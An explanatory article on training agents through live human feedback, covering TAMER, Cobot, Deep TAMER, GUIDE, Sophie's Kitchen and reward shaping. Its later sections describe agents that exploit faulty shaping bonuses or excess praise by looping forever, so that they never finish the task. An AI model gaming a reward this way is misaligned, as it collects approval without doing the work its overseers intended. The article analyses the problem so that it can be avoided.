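# Teaching agents through live human feedback: shaping, demonstration, intervention and the cost of constant supervision

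## What does it mean to teach an agent while it learns?

Interactive teaching is a branch of machine learning in which a person trains a program or robot while it acts. The program or robot, called the agent, repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. The person watching it is called the teacher, or in many papers the trainer, supervisor or expert. The teacher can mark the agent's behaviour as good or bad, tell it what to do, show it how, or take over the controls.

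Most of the methods build on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. Taylor (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* that people are involved from the start, because someone has to decide what the agent observes, which actions it can take and what earns it points. Textbooks leave these people out and draw a loop between the agent and its environment. In live teaching, a person also takes part in that loop while the agent learns.

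### A robot and a charging dock

In a simple example, a small robot stands in a corridor of four squares, with a charging dock just past the fourth. The *state* is the description of the situation on which the robot bases its choice, in this case the number of its square. The robot has two *actions*, moving towards the dock and moving away from it. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the best policy here is always to move towards the dock. The *task reward* is a programmed score that follows each action. Each move scores −1, except the move onto the dock, which scores 100. Together, the states, actions, rewards and probabilities of getting from one state to another make up a Markov decision process.

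A reinforcement-learning agent usually aims for the highest *return*, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

From the first square the direct route yields −1, −1, −1 and then 100. With γ = 1 the return is 97. With γ = 0.9 it is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 72.9, or about 70. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and the robot in the first square has no reason to set off, since a move in either direction yields the same −1. An agent with γ = 0 is *myopic*. It can still do well if someone, such as a human teacher, immediately scores each move by how good it is.

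The docking run is an *episodic* task because it ends at the dock, and the robot then starts again from the first square. If the job were to keep the corridor clean without ever running out of battery, there would be no final move, and the task would be *continuing*. Discounting matters more in continuing tasks. A reward of one point per step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9, but the total grows without limit when γ = 1.

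### What each signal asks of the teacher

The robot doesn't need a teacher to find the dock when there are only four squares. But in a real building with stairs and glass doors, it might lose a point per move for hours before finding the dock by chance, and a person who knows the way could save it most of that search.

The least demanding way to help is *evaluative feedback*. For example, when the robot turns into a dead end, the teacher presses a button for "bad". According to *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), the teacher only needs to be able to watch the behaviour, judge its quality and send a signal that can be converted to a number. The teacher doesn't need to be able to drive the robot or know which turn would have been right. The drawback is that "bad" only counts against one move, and the robot still has to find a better one.

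With *advice*, the teacher tells the agent which action would be better, as in "when the battery is low and the lift is ahead, turn left". The teacher must know the right action and when it is right, and must put both into a form the agent can use. In 2009 that often meant a scripting language, which most people could not use. Agents built on language models accept plain English, and *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey of such agents, groups instructions with critiques and demonstrations as "guidance". Knox and Stone raise another obstacle, which better language processing does not remove. A trainer can often see that the agent did badly without knowing why, and then has no advice to give.

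For a *demonstration*, the teacher steers the robot to the dock by remote control while it records each state and the action taken there. This takes skill at the task. Knox and Stone mention simulated helicopters, which only an expert can fly, and robots with more moving parts than a simple controller can handle. Taylor notes that a pilot can demonstrate flying, while a layperson can still call a flight "good" or "bad", or pick the better of two. Algorithms also tend to require more than competence. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) explicitly states the usual assumption that the demonstration is optimal by the teacher's own internal standard. A demonstration also does not respond to anything the agent has done, which is a weakness for behaviour cloning, where the agent directly copies the recorded actions.

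An *intervention* responds to what the agent is doing. If a robot rolls towards the stairs, the teacher can block the move, or take the controls, drive it clear and hand control back. This is probably the most demanding signal to give, because the teacher has to keep watching, see the failure coming early enough to prevent it and, when taking over, drive well from an awkward position. People do not always manage the last part. *OHP-RL* (2026), on robot manipulation, notes recent work that recognises human interventions as sometimes suboptimal.

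An intervention also contains the other signals. The takeover implies that the robot was doing badly, and the recovery is a short demonstration that starts from the robot's own mistake. Robot-learning systems use both parts. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), Sirius treats takeovers both as corrections and as evidence of how far the person trusted the robot, and HIL-SERL stores the corrective moves in two memories, one holding demonstrations and the other holding the robot's own experience.

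Some kinds of feedback are compromises between these signals. *CueLearner* (2025) uses relative feedback, in which the teacher picks from a few options, such as "further left", to indicate how an action should change, without having to supply the best action. This gives the agent more information than "bad" and requires less of the teacher than a demonstration. In general, more informative signals usually require a teacher who knows more.

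### Shaping as animal trainers mean it

Training by evaluative feedback often goes by the name of *shaping*, and the word has two meanings that are easy to mix up.

The older sense of "shaping" comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied how rewards change animal behaviour. To shape an animal is to reward successive approximations of the target behaviour. To teach a dog to spin clockwise, the trainer first rewards even a slight turn of the head to the right, then only a turn of the body, and so on up to a full spin. In clicker training, the trainer marks each step with a small metal device that makes a sharp click. The click means nothing to the dog at first, so the trainer follows it with a treat 20 to 50 times until the dog responds to the sound alone. After that, the trainer can click at the exact moment of a good movement and save the treat for the finished spin.

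Roboticists borrowed the idea early. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) reports a wheeled research robot that learned several tasks this way, by editing a stock of built-in action sequences. Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002), in *Robotic clicker training*, then adapted the clicker method to AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot dog. The fullest account is a patent, Kaplan and Oudeyer (2004), *Training of autonomous robots*. (It lists shaping as "not used yet" on autonomous robots, which overlooks the 1997 work.)

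In the patent's example, the spoken word "good" serves as the click, and "Bravo!" or a pat on the head serves as the treat. The trainer wants AIBO to dig, which it almost never does unprompted. The trainer keeps quiet when AIBO walks or kicks, but says "good" when it sits, because digging requires sitting. AIBO then tries behaviours close to sitting. It hears "good" again when it lifts its left front paw as if to wave, and "Bravo!" when it finally scratches the ground. Next, the trainer adds a command word. The word might refer to the whole chain of sitting, waving and digging or only to the last step, so AIBO performs the chain and then shorter versions of it until another "Bravo!" shows which one the trainer meant.

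Kaplan and Oudeyer had first tried a simpler method, in which the trainer waited for the robot to sit unprompted and then named the action. This took too long when there were many behaviours to name. In informal trials of the clicker method, people with no experience of dog training learned it easily and treated it as a game. Success depended on whether the robot's built-in map of similar behaviours matched the trainer's sense of which behaviours were closer to the goal. As Knox and Stone point out, nobody measured the result against an explicit performance standard, so the work does little more than demonstrate the idea.

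### Shaping as a bonus on the task reward

In much of reinforcement learning, shaping instead means adding a bonus F to the task reward R. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that the agent trains on R + F, but its designers still judge it on R alone. The bonus is a programmed hint, so no person needs to be involved, but a carelessly designed one can ruin the policy.

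Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Klassen (2016), in slides of the same title, illustrates the problem with numbers that fit the corridor. If the robot gets three extra points for each step towards the dock, then with γ = 1 it earns 2 for a step forward and still loses 1 for a step back. It gains a point each time it shuttles between the first two squares, so it can always score more by making another round trip before docking. With γ = 0.9, endless shuttling is worth about 6 and docking about 78, so the same bonus does no harm when the agent discounts future rewards more heavily. Klassen also cites a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

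The repair is to take back on the way out whatever the bonus gave on the way in. Assign each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and let a move from s to s′ earn

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the four squares have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the dock also has 9, then with γ = 1 a step forward between squares still gains three extra points, but a step back now loses three. A round trip therefore loses two points, as it did with no bonus. Every route from the first square to the dock collects exactly 9 points in bonuses, however many steps it takes. The general proof works the same way: along any path of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the discounted bonuses sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a continuing task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term approaches zero as T grows. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's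 return by the same amount and does not change the ranking of policies.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that a bonus of any other form may lead to a worse policy unless one assumes more about the environment. In an episodic task, where a run might end at the dock or with a flat battery, the leftover potential must not reward one ending over another. Bahrpeyma gives the standard fix, which is to set the potential to zero at every end state. A good candidate for the potential elsewhere is an estimate of the best return available from each state. In one of the 1999 grid-world tests, where a move went as intended 80% of the time, Ng, Harada and Russell used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

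None of this protects an agent that simply adds a teacher's "good" and "bad" to its task reward. A teacher who praises each step towards the dock and stays silent about steps away recreates the faulty bonus. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change during training, so a person's judgments could in principle update Φ, but raw feedback added to the reward has no such guarantee. Knox and Stone's method, TAMER, predicts the trainer's feedback and leaves out the task reward. *Interactive shaping* means training through live evaluative feedback, which is close to Skinner's sense of "shaping", while *reward shaping* means adding a bonus to the task reward.

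### Cobot and its 254 teachers

The best early record of how people reward and punish a learning agent comes from outside robotics. Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where users chatted and acted by typing verbs. It spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held between five and twenty people. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues gave the agent nine actions to choose from every few minutes, such as raising a topic, introducing two users, starting a word game or staying silent. Anyone could type "reward" or "punish". Hugs also counted as reward and spanks as punishment, but with less weight.

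Cobot treated this feedback as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, crediting it to the latest action and, more weakly, to earlier ones. It learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room, so that no single enthusiastic user could dominate. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) gives another reason for this design. Cobot received fewer than 700 training examples a month, so it had to learn quickly or users would see no effect and lose interest.

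Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 3,171 of them, about one in twenty, received any feedback. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 gave it 20 times or fewer. One person, "User M", gave feedback 594 times and clearly preferred a word game called a roll call. Cobot's policy for User M learned to choose roll calls with probability 0.99, and its behaviour changed visibly whenever User M was present. For most users, the policy stayed close to random.

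By the usual measure the experiment failed, because average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. Users may have tired of tricks they had enjoyed at first, though the researchers admit this is hard to quantify. Users may also have stopped giving feedback once Cobot had learned what they wanted. The evidence for the second explanation is better but comes from only two of the most dedicated trainers, who gave less and less feedback even as Cobot's behaviour came to match their preferences. Either way, a programmed reward continues regardless of anyone's interest, while a person's silence can mean satisfaction, boredom or absence.

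### Live teaching, and running without a pause

Cobot's users taught it live. They judged what it did, and their judgments changed what it did next. Much of current practice separates these steps. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* criticises robotics for coming to favour huge collections of recorded data, with people demonstrating first and robots learning afterwards in isolation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does something similar for language models. People compare outputs, and a reward model trained on their choices then stands in for them. The boundary is not sharp, since developers can collect fresh comparisons and retrain. The important difference is whether a person is there to react to what the agent is doing now. Live teaching lets that person stop a mistake in progress, which a stored judgment cannot do, but it requires them to be present.

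The kind of task does not determine how long the person must be present. A continuing task has no final step, whereas *continuous operation* means that the agent runs for long periods, or around the clock, with no natural pause for its supervisor. A robot that repeats two-minute docking runs all night operates continuously, even though its task is episodic. A robot with an endless cleaning task does not operate continuously if a researcher only tries it out for twenty minutes.

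Cobot had been online almost continuously since September 1999, with nobody assigned to supervise it. This was acceptable because a mistake such as an unwanted roll call does very little harm. A robot near a staircase would need someone watching it at all hours.

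## How can an agent learn from "good" and "bad" alone?

Cobot tried to maximise its total reward, minus punishments, over time, as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent does with its task reward. In Knox and Stone's TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the agent instead learns to predict how the teacher will score each action, and takes the action with the highest predicted score. It receives no task reward, so good behaviour is whatever the teacher approves of. A teacher could, for example, train the corridor robot to stay away from its dock.

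### The TAMER loop

Let H(s, a) be the feedback the teacher would give for action a in state s. The agent has no access to H, so it maintains an estimate, Ĥ. At every time step it goes through the same loop:

1. It checks for any feedback, h, since the previous step.
2. If there is some, it compares h with its prediction for the previous action and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error.
3. It observes the new state and predicts the feedback for each available action.
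4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose the corridor robot's model starts by predicting 0 for both moves in the first square, and the robot breaks the tie by moving away from the dock. The teacher presses "bad", which counts as −1, so the error is −1 − 0 = −1. If the model corrects a tenth of each error, its prediction for moving away falls to −0.1. The prediction for moving towards the dock is still 0, so the robot tries that next time.

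Many reinforcement-learning agents sometimes act at random to avoid missing a better option. Knox and Stone found that their agents could do without this, because each "bad" lowers the agent's rating of its preferred action until another action ranks higher. However, the agent might never try an action whose value the teacher doesn't know.

When the teacher is silent, h is 0 and the agent skips step 2. It doesn't treat silence as a score of zero because, as with Cobot's users, silence may mean satisfaction or absence. The agent keeps acting on its model, so after the teacher leaves it can still use what it has learned.

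### Why this is supervised learning

A robot that earns 100 points at the dock has to work out which of its earlier moves led to the reward, and the important one may have come hundreds of steps before. This is the *credit assignment* problem, one of the main reasons reinforcement learning is slow. An attentive teacher solves most of it for the agent. Someone who presses "good" when the robot turns into the right corridor already knows that the corridor leads to the dock, and so is judging the turn by its long-term effects. The agent can therefore treat the press as a label on a recent state and action. Fitting a model to labelled examples is *supervised learning*, as in learning to recognise spam from marked emails.

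TAMER sets γ, the discount factor in the return formula, to 0. On the paper's companion website, Knox and Stone explain how to turn Sarsa, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, into TAMER. Besides setting γ to 0, the programmer replaces the task reward with h, skips the update when h is 0, and always picks the action that looks best. The programmer also turns off the mechanism that passes credit back to earlier steps and considers reducing the step size to 0.01 or less. Ignoring future praise also helps because an agent that adds it up may find ways to collect praise without finishing the task.

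All of this depends on the teacher's foresight. The labels may be wrong if part of the behaviour is hidden or its results appear much later, and Knox and Stone left such tasks for future work. They also suspected that teachers raise their standards as the agent improves, which would change H over time. They had not tested this, but they chose models that could keep adjusting. The predictions don't have to match the teacher's scores exactly, because the agent makes the same choices as long as Ĥ ranks the actions in each state in the same order as H.

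### Which action did the teacher mean?

TAMER still has a small credit assignment problem because people take time to react. A teacher can judge each action before the next begins if the agent acts every few seconds, but if it acts several times a second, the action is already over by the time the teacher presses a key.

Knox and Stone handle this by assuming a probability distribution for the delay between an action and the key press. The credit for a time step is the probability that the press refers to it, which is the area under the distribution between the step's start and end. In one of their experiments, steps lasted about 0.15 seconds, and the assumed delay was spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. That window is 0.4 seconds long, so each step's credit is its overlap with the window divided by 0.4:

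| Time step | Seconds before the key press | Overlap with the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0 to 0.15 | none | 0 |
| Second newest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third newest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth newest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The newest step gets nothing because nobody reacts in under 0.2 seconds. The credits add up to 1, and the agent uses them to combine the four steps into a single training example. Suppose the four steps have no features in common, the model predicts 0 for all of them, and the teacher presses "good", worth 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the predictions rise by 0, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.0375. The calculation assumes that the teacher had one particular step in mind. That won't always be true, but Knox and Stone expected little harm because neighbouring steps share the credit anyway.

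### Nine Tetris teachers and nineteen drivers

The two experiments in the 2009 paper test the method at different speeds. In Tetris, the agent chooses where each falling piece lands. Each action takes more than a second, so a teacher can judge every placement. Nine people trained Tetris agents, with a prize for the best one. They pressed "p" for positive and "n" for negative, and could press repeatedly for emphasis. Knox and Stone instructed them to judge each piece while the next one was falling.

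By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. The nearest competitor in Knox and Stone's comparison cleared 5 lines at that point and needed 120 games to reach 50. Its developers had rejected a version that cleared about 42 lines in its third game, because it had lost the skill by the fifth. Slower methods eventually played far better. One form of policy iteration reached 3,183 lines per game, and a genetic algorithm reached 586,103 after 3,000 games, though it learned nothing in the first 500.

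The count of three games slightly understates the human effort behind TAMER's result, because it includes only the games the final agent played and leaves out each teacher's two earlier practice runs. Still, about ten minutes of practice and a session of about fifteen minutes is a small burden compared with thousands of games if each game uses time or other resources, as it would on a physical robot.

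Most of the teachers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game. They said they didn't think they could make the agent any better, so their stopping is weak evidence of fatigue. The emailed instructions for AI students also told them they could speed up the game and stop if they got bored with an agent that never lost. From the sixth game on, most agents played with a fixed policy, and changes in the average came from the luck of the pieces. One agent cleared 809 lines in a single game.

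The other experiment used Mountain Car, a standard test in which a simulated car between two hills must rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one. The agent chooses an action about every 0.15 seconds, which is why it needs the credit calculation above. The nineteen teachers first drove the car themselves until they knew what a nearly optimal run looked like. Each then trained three agents for 20 episodes apiece, with the first agent as practice.

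Knox and Stone compared the agents with two versions of Sarsa, one tuned for the best total over 3 episodes and the other for the best total over 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes and then did about as well. The five best teachers produced agents that consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while agents from the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. Some of that gap must be luck, because Knox and Stone ranked the teachers by the same runs. Technical training doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the four teachers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

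After training, Mountain Car teachers were also told to speed up the agent and watch 50 more episodes to check that it never got stuck. If it did, they had to slow it down, punish it and watch another 50.

### Learning from images

The original TAMER agents used a linear model, which learned a weight for each numerical feature that researchers had chosen to describe a situation. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced this model with a deep neural network that takes in screen images. The researchers tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where a state consists of the two latest screens, or 51,200 pixel values. A 15-minute session produces roughly 1,000 pieces of feedback, which is very little data for training an image network from scratch.

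Deep TAMER deals with this shortage in two ways. First, before the teacher starts, a network learns to compress screens into 100 numbers from which a second network can rebuild them. The screens come from random play, so this stage needs no human help. The teacher then only has to train a small network that turns the 100 numbers into a prediction for each action. Second, the agent stores each piece of feedback with the steps it might refer to and learns from the stored feedback every 10 time steps, while new feedback arrives only about every 25.

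Deep TAMER also changed how credit is used. TAMER compares the feedback with one blended prediction, whereas Deep TAMER compares it with the prediction for each step and uses the credits as weights. Suppose a "good" worth 1 is credited equally to two steps with predictions of 0 and 2. The blended prediction is already 1, so TAMER makes no change, but Deep TAMER moves both predictions towards 1. Warnell and colleagues also widened the delay window to between 0.2 and 4 seconds, because the teachers liked to see how many pins fell before giving feedback. When they tried a distribution that put most of the credit on shorter delays, the agents did worse.

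Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised teaching for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15. After 7 minutes the agents' average score passed the teachers' average, and by the end it had passed that of a professional game tester. Six of the nine agents beat the person who had trained them. This supports the claim that people can teach an agent to do a task better than they can do it themselves, at least when the task is easier to judge than to do. Two standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes, and published results after days of training ranged from 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270.

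Warnell and colleagues also had nine people train the original TAMER on the same images, and it failed. This is weak evidence against TAMER with well-chosen features, because a linear model has almost no chance of learning from raw pixels. Bowling is also a favourable case for human feedback, because the result of a roll is obvious to anyone watching, while the game gives a reinforcement-learning algorithm few rewards to learn from. The researchers tested no other game because human teaching data is hard to collect.

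### Continuous feedback and a simulated teacher

A key press carries little information, since a decent roll and a perfect one may both get a "good", and the teacher has to keep deciding when to press. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had the teacher hover a mouse over a window instead, and the pointer's position gave a score between −1 and 1 at every time step. Because the scores arrive constantly, GUIDE shifts them all back by a fixed delay instead of distributing credit. The delay was 2 seconds in Bowling and 1 second in the other tasks, which the researchers chose by trying the system themselves.

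GUIDE also drops TAMER's central idea. It adds the teacher's score to the task reward and trains an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on the sum, with a discount factor of 0.99. Like any raw feedback added to a reward, the scores could lead to a worse policy, but this method lets GUIDE use a task reward that is informative but rare. In one of its tasks, an agent searching a maze gets 10 points for finding the treasure and loses a point for every step. For most of an episode, the reward is the same whether or not the agent is searching well, but a person watching can judge the difference.

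In GUIDE, the teacher gives feedback for 10 minutes while a separate network learns to imitate the scores. The network then replaces the teacher for another 10 minutes of training. TAMER's model can also be used after the teacher stops, but it only chooses actions, and the agent learns nothing new. GUIDE's simulated teacher scores behaviour that the person never saw, and the policy keeps changing in response. This saves human time, but any mistake in the imitation can shape the policy while nobody is watching.

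Earlier experiments with live feedback had usually involved fewer than ten people, often including the system's designers. Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults with no knowledge of the tasks or algorithms and paid them $20 per session. The tasks were a modified Bowling, the treasure hunt, and hide-and-seek, in which the agent chases a programmed opponent. All the methods did about equally well in Bowling. In the two maze tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than the same algorithm's without a teacher, and it reached that algorithm's final level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 teachers, it also beat an updated version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points.

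The comparison with Deep TAMER changes several things at once. GUIDE's agents received the task reward and looked ahead, while the Deep TAMER agents relied on human feedback alone and considered only the next score. The mouse may account for some of GUIDE's advantage, but the experiment can't show how much. The evidence for the simulated teacher is also thin. Zhang and colleagues show that it gives sensible scores in episodes it had not seen before, but that doesn't measure how much the agent gains from it.

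The gap between good and bad teachers remained. Before the training sessions, participants took six short tests of skills such as reaction speed and mentally rotating shapes. People with higher scores tended to train better agents, and the two puzzles about rotating and fitting shapes were the best predictors. The strength of the link is unclear because the paper gives a correlation of 7.522. This must be a misprint, since a correlation cannot exceed 1.

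### Scores that change during a session

A simulated teacher can only be as consistent as the person it imitates. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the recordings from the 50 GUIDE participants and found that people often gave widely different scores when an agent did nearly the same thing at different times. Ji and Chen think that teachers reward any attempt at exploring early on and later expect the agent to head for the goal, which is close to what Knox and Stone suspected in 2009. Lapses of attention would produce a similar scatter, though, so the recordings are stronger evidence that people are inconsistent than of why they are.

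Pref-GUIDE therefore ignores the scores' absolute values and only compares moments that are close together. It takes 10 consecutive scores, covering 5 seconds, and turns them into 45 pairs, each with a label for which moment the teacher preferred. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, the pair counts as a tie. A reward model then learns to give the preferred moment a higher value r, under the assumption that

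P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

For example, a difference of 1 between the two values means the teacher would prefer A about 73% of the time. The teacher does no extra work, since all the comparisons come from scores they have already given.

Ji and Chen replaced GUIDE's simulated teacher with this model and let the agents train without people for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the maze tasks. With the 15 teachers who had done best on the cognitive tests, their model beat GUIDE in all three tasks. With all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt, presumably because comparing nearby scores doesn't help when a teacher's scores are mostly noise. Ji and Chen then had the 50 individual models vote on each pair and trained another model on the results. This version did best in every task, and in both maze tasks it beat a detailed reward function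 designed by experts. It performed about as well with all 50 teachers as with the best 15, so nobody had to screen them. But using 50 people for 10 minutes each takes more than eight hours of human time per maze task, compared with 10 minutes for GUIDE.

### Where the method stands in 2026

Few recent systems train a robot from scratch on "good" and "bad". In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies of robots that learned from people between 2020 and 2025. They conclude that human feedback alone does not produce a good enough policy. Developers often train the robot in simulation first, sometimes with synthetic feedback, and then bring in people to adjust the result. The review only covers studies that measured effects on both the robot and the person, so it may miss purely technical successes.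 But Deep TAMER, which needed pre-training on images, and GUIDE, which needed a task reward, fit the same pattern.

TAMER lets the teacher choose when to give feedback, and this choice can affect what feedback they give. In a virtual-reality experiment by Coroiu and colleagues, 44 people sorted crates next to a robot and gave a thumbs up or down on whether it kept enough distance. One group did this whenever they liked, and the other answered a prompt after every third crate. The prompts produced more feedback, an average of 9.2 responses against 5.2, with no clear difference in reported mental effort. But 93% of the prompted responses were positive, against 78% of the voluntary ones, and the voluntary responses better reflected how safe people said they had felt. The prompts may have encouraged approval by appearing just after a successful delivery. The robot did not learn from the feedback,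 so the experiment doesn't show which group would have trained it better.

People also tend to praise too much. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) reports a pilot study in which 14 participants watched clips of a robot arm moving a soft toy. Half of the clips showed failures, yet people gave on average 1.7 times as much praise as blame, or 2.65 times as much when the robot had a cute face. The effect of the face could be due to chance (p = 0.061). Eggers and colleagues also tried a version of TAMER that randomly turns some praise into blame when a teacher keeps approving of bad moves. It did better than plain TAMER in a small grid world when there was too much praise. But it needs a task reward to identify the bad moves, so it loses TAMER's advantage of working without one.

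Other researchers want to replace the button with a reading of the teacher's brain activity. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes work with error-related potentials, electrical signals that the brain produces involuntarily when a person notices a mistake. These can reduce the effort of giving feedback, but the person still has to watch the robot closely enough to notice its mistakes. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) used a slower signal, blood flow in the brain, recorded while 21 people watched or steered a simulated robot arm. A program decoded the recordings into judgments of the arm's actions with moderate accuracy. The arm learned to pick up and place a cube more reliably when these judgments were used to adjust its estimates of how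 good each action was. Adding them to the reward, as GUIDE does with its mouse scores, made little or no difference.

The recordings were made before training, so nobody was teaching the robot live. The decoder had also learned what counts as a good action from a nearly optimal policy, so the robot may have been learning what that policy would do rather than what the 21 people thought.

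## What goes wrong when an agent tries to maximise human approval?

TAMER only predicts how the teacher will score the next action. An agent that tries to maximise the total approval it receives over time, as Cobot did, can go wrong because people don't always use a reward button to judge what the agent has just done, and because the agent can sometimes collect more praise by never finishing its task.

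### Teaching Sophie to bake a cake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal studied how people give reward in a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen. Sophie is a simulated robot that can turn between a shelf, a table and an oven, and can pick up, put down or use flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. To bake a cake, it must mix the flour and eggs in the bowl, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt with a penalty. Sophie learns by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

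The 18 participants could teach Sophie only by sending rewards. They dragged the mouse up for a positive reward or down for a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. They could click on an object first to mark the reward as being about that object. Sophie's algorithm did not use these marks, which were only there to show the researchers what people meant. Participants earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could then bake alone, and all but one succeeded. They had no training for the task, but they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so not all were novices.

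The instructions described every message as feedback, but for eight people, fewer than half of the rewards they attached to an object were about the one Sophie had last used. Thomaz and colleagues also looked for rewards that could only be hints. The game starts with an empty bowl on the shelf, so praising the bowl while Sophie faces the shelf only makes sense as a suggestion to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 people gave such praise to the empty bowl or the empty tray. Many confirmed in interviews that they had been trying to direct Sophie. Others said they had never understood what clicking on an object did, so some of this praise may have come from confusion.

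Q-learning credits a hint to the wrong action. If the teacher praises the bowl just after Sophie puts the eggs back on the shelf, Sophie becomes more likely to put the eggs back next time. In a second paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) therefore separated hints from feedback. The left mouse button still sent feedback, while the right button pointed Sophie to an object. Sophie paused for a hint before each action and, if it received one, chose an action involving that object. Learning improved significantly on several measures. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising the pair's later journal article, reports that Sophie needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task when people could give hints as well as feedback.

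Hints also take the teacher's attention, and they are wasted when the agent already has a clear favourite. *Socially guided machine learning* (Thomaz, 2006) describes a version in which Sophie looked for a second at each object it was considering. Players who saw this gave 48% of their hints when Sophie had at least three equally good options, compared with 36% for players who did not.

*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* applies a similar idea by redesigning TAMER to accept feedback on what a robot is about to do as well as on what it has done. The redesigned version runs on a humanoid robot called Nexi. If someone says "bad" as a robot turns towards the stairs, it could learn to avoid them without falling first.

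### Why people praise more than they blame

On average, 69.8% of the rewards Sophie received were positive. Even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly, 16 of the 18 people gave more positive rewards than negative ones. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' first assumption, that the rewards were mostly positive because Sophie improved.

One possible reason is that people use praise to encourage a learner, and several participants said they thought Sophie would learn better from praise. In a later version of the game, people could direct a reward at Sophie itself, separately from feedback on the task. According to MacQuarrie, this evened out the positive and negative rewards, which suggests that some of the earlier praise had been encouragement.

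People may also give up on punishment because nothing visible happens when they use it. Thomaz tested a version of Sophie that reversed its last action, where possible, after a clearly negative reward, for example by putting down the wrong object after picking it up. In an online study with 97 players, this cut the average number of failed attempts from 6.9 to 4.4 and the number of actions before the first finished cake by 21%. The result shows that "bad" often means "go back", but not whether players praised Sophie any less.

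Unlike Cobot's users, Sophie's teachers did not lose interest, though staying interested is much easier for a single paid session than for Cobot's five months. They gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session as they noticed that their feedback was working.

People also favour praise when they train agents other than Sophie. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) checked the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive the Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more praise than blame, and one had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines in a game, but their teachers still gave them more praise than blame.

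### An agent that never finishes

Generous praise does little harm to a myopic agent, but it can ruin the behaviour of one that looks further ahead, because it can create what Knox and Stone call *positive circuits*. A positive circuit is a series of moves that returns the agent to where it started and earns more praise than blame.

Suppose a teacher gives the corridor robot +2 for each step towards the dock and −1 for each step away, and the episode ends at the dock. In the fourth square, one step from the dock, finishing is worth 2, because no further praise can follow. The robot could instead step back and forth forever, earning −1, 2, −1, 2 and so on. The first round trip is worth −1 + 2γ, and each later trip counts γ² times as much as the one before it, so the total is

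(2γ − 1) / (1 − γ²).

With γ = 0.9 this is 0.8/0.19, or 4.21. That is more than 2, so the robot never docks. The two values are equal at about γ = 0.82, and below that the robot prefers to dock. With γ = 1 the total grows without limit, so no reward for docking could be large enough to make the robot dock.

The faulty shaping bonus produced the same step-by-step scores, but it did no harm at γ = 0.9 because the task reward for docking was large. Here there is no such reward unless the teacher thinks to add one, and it might have to be very large. With γ = 0.99, shuttling is worth about 49, so the teacher would have to reward docking about 25 times as strongly as an ordinary step.

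A myopic robot (γ = 0) avoids the problem. It compares 2 for the step forward with −1 for the step back, so it docks.

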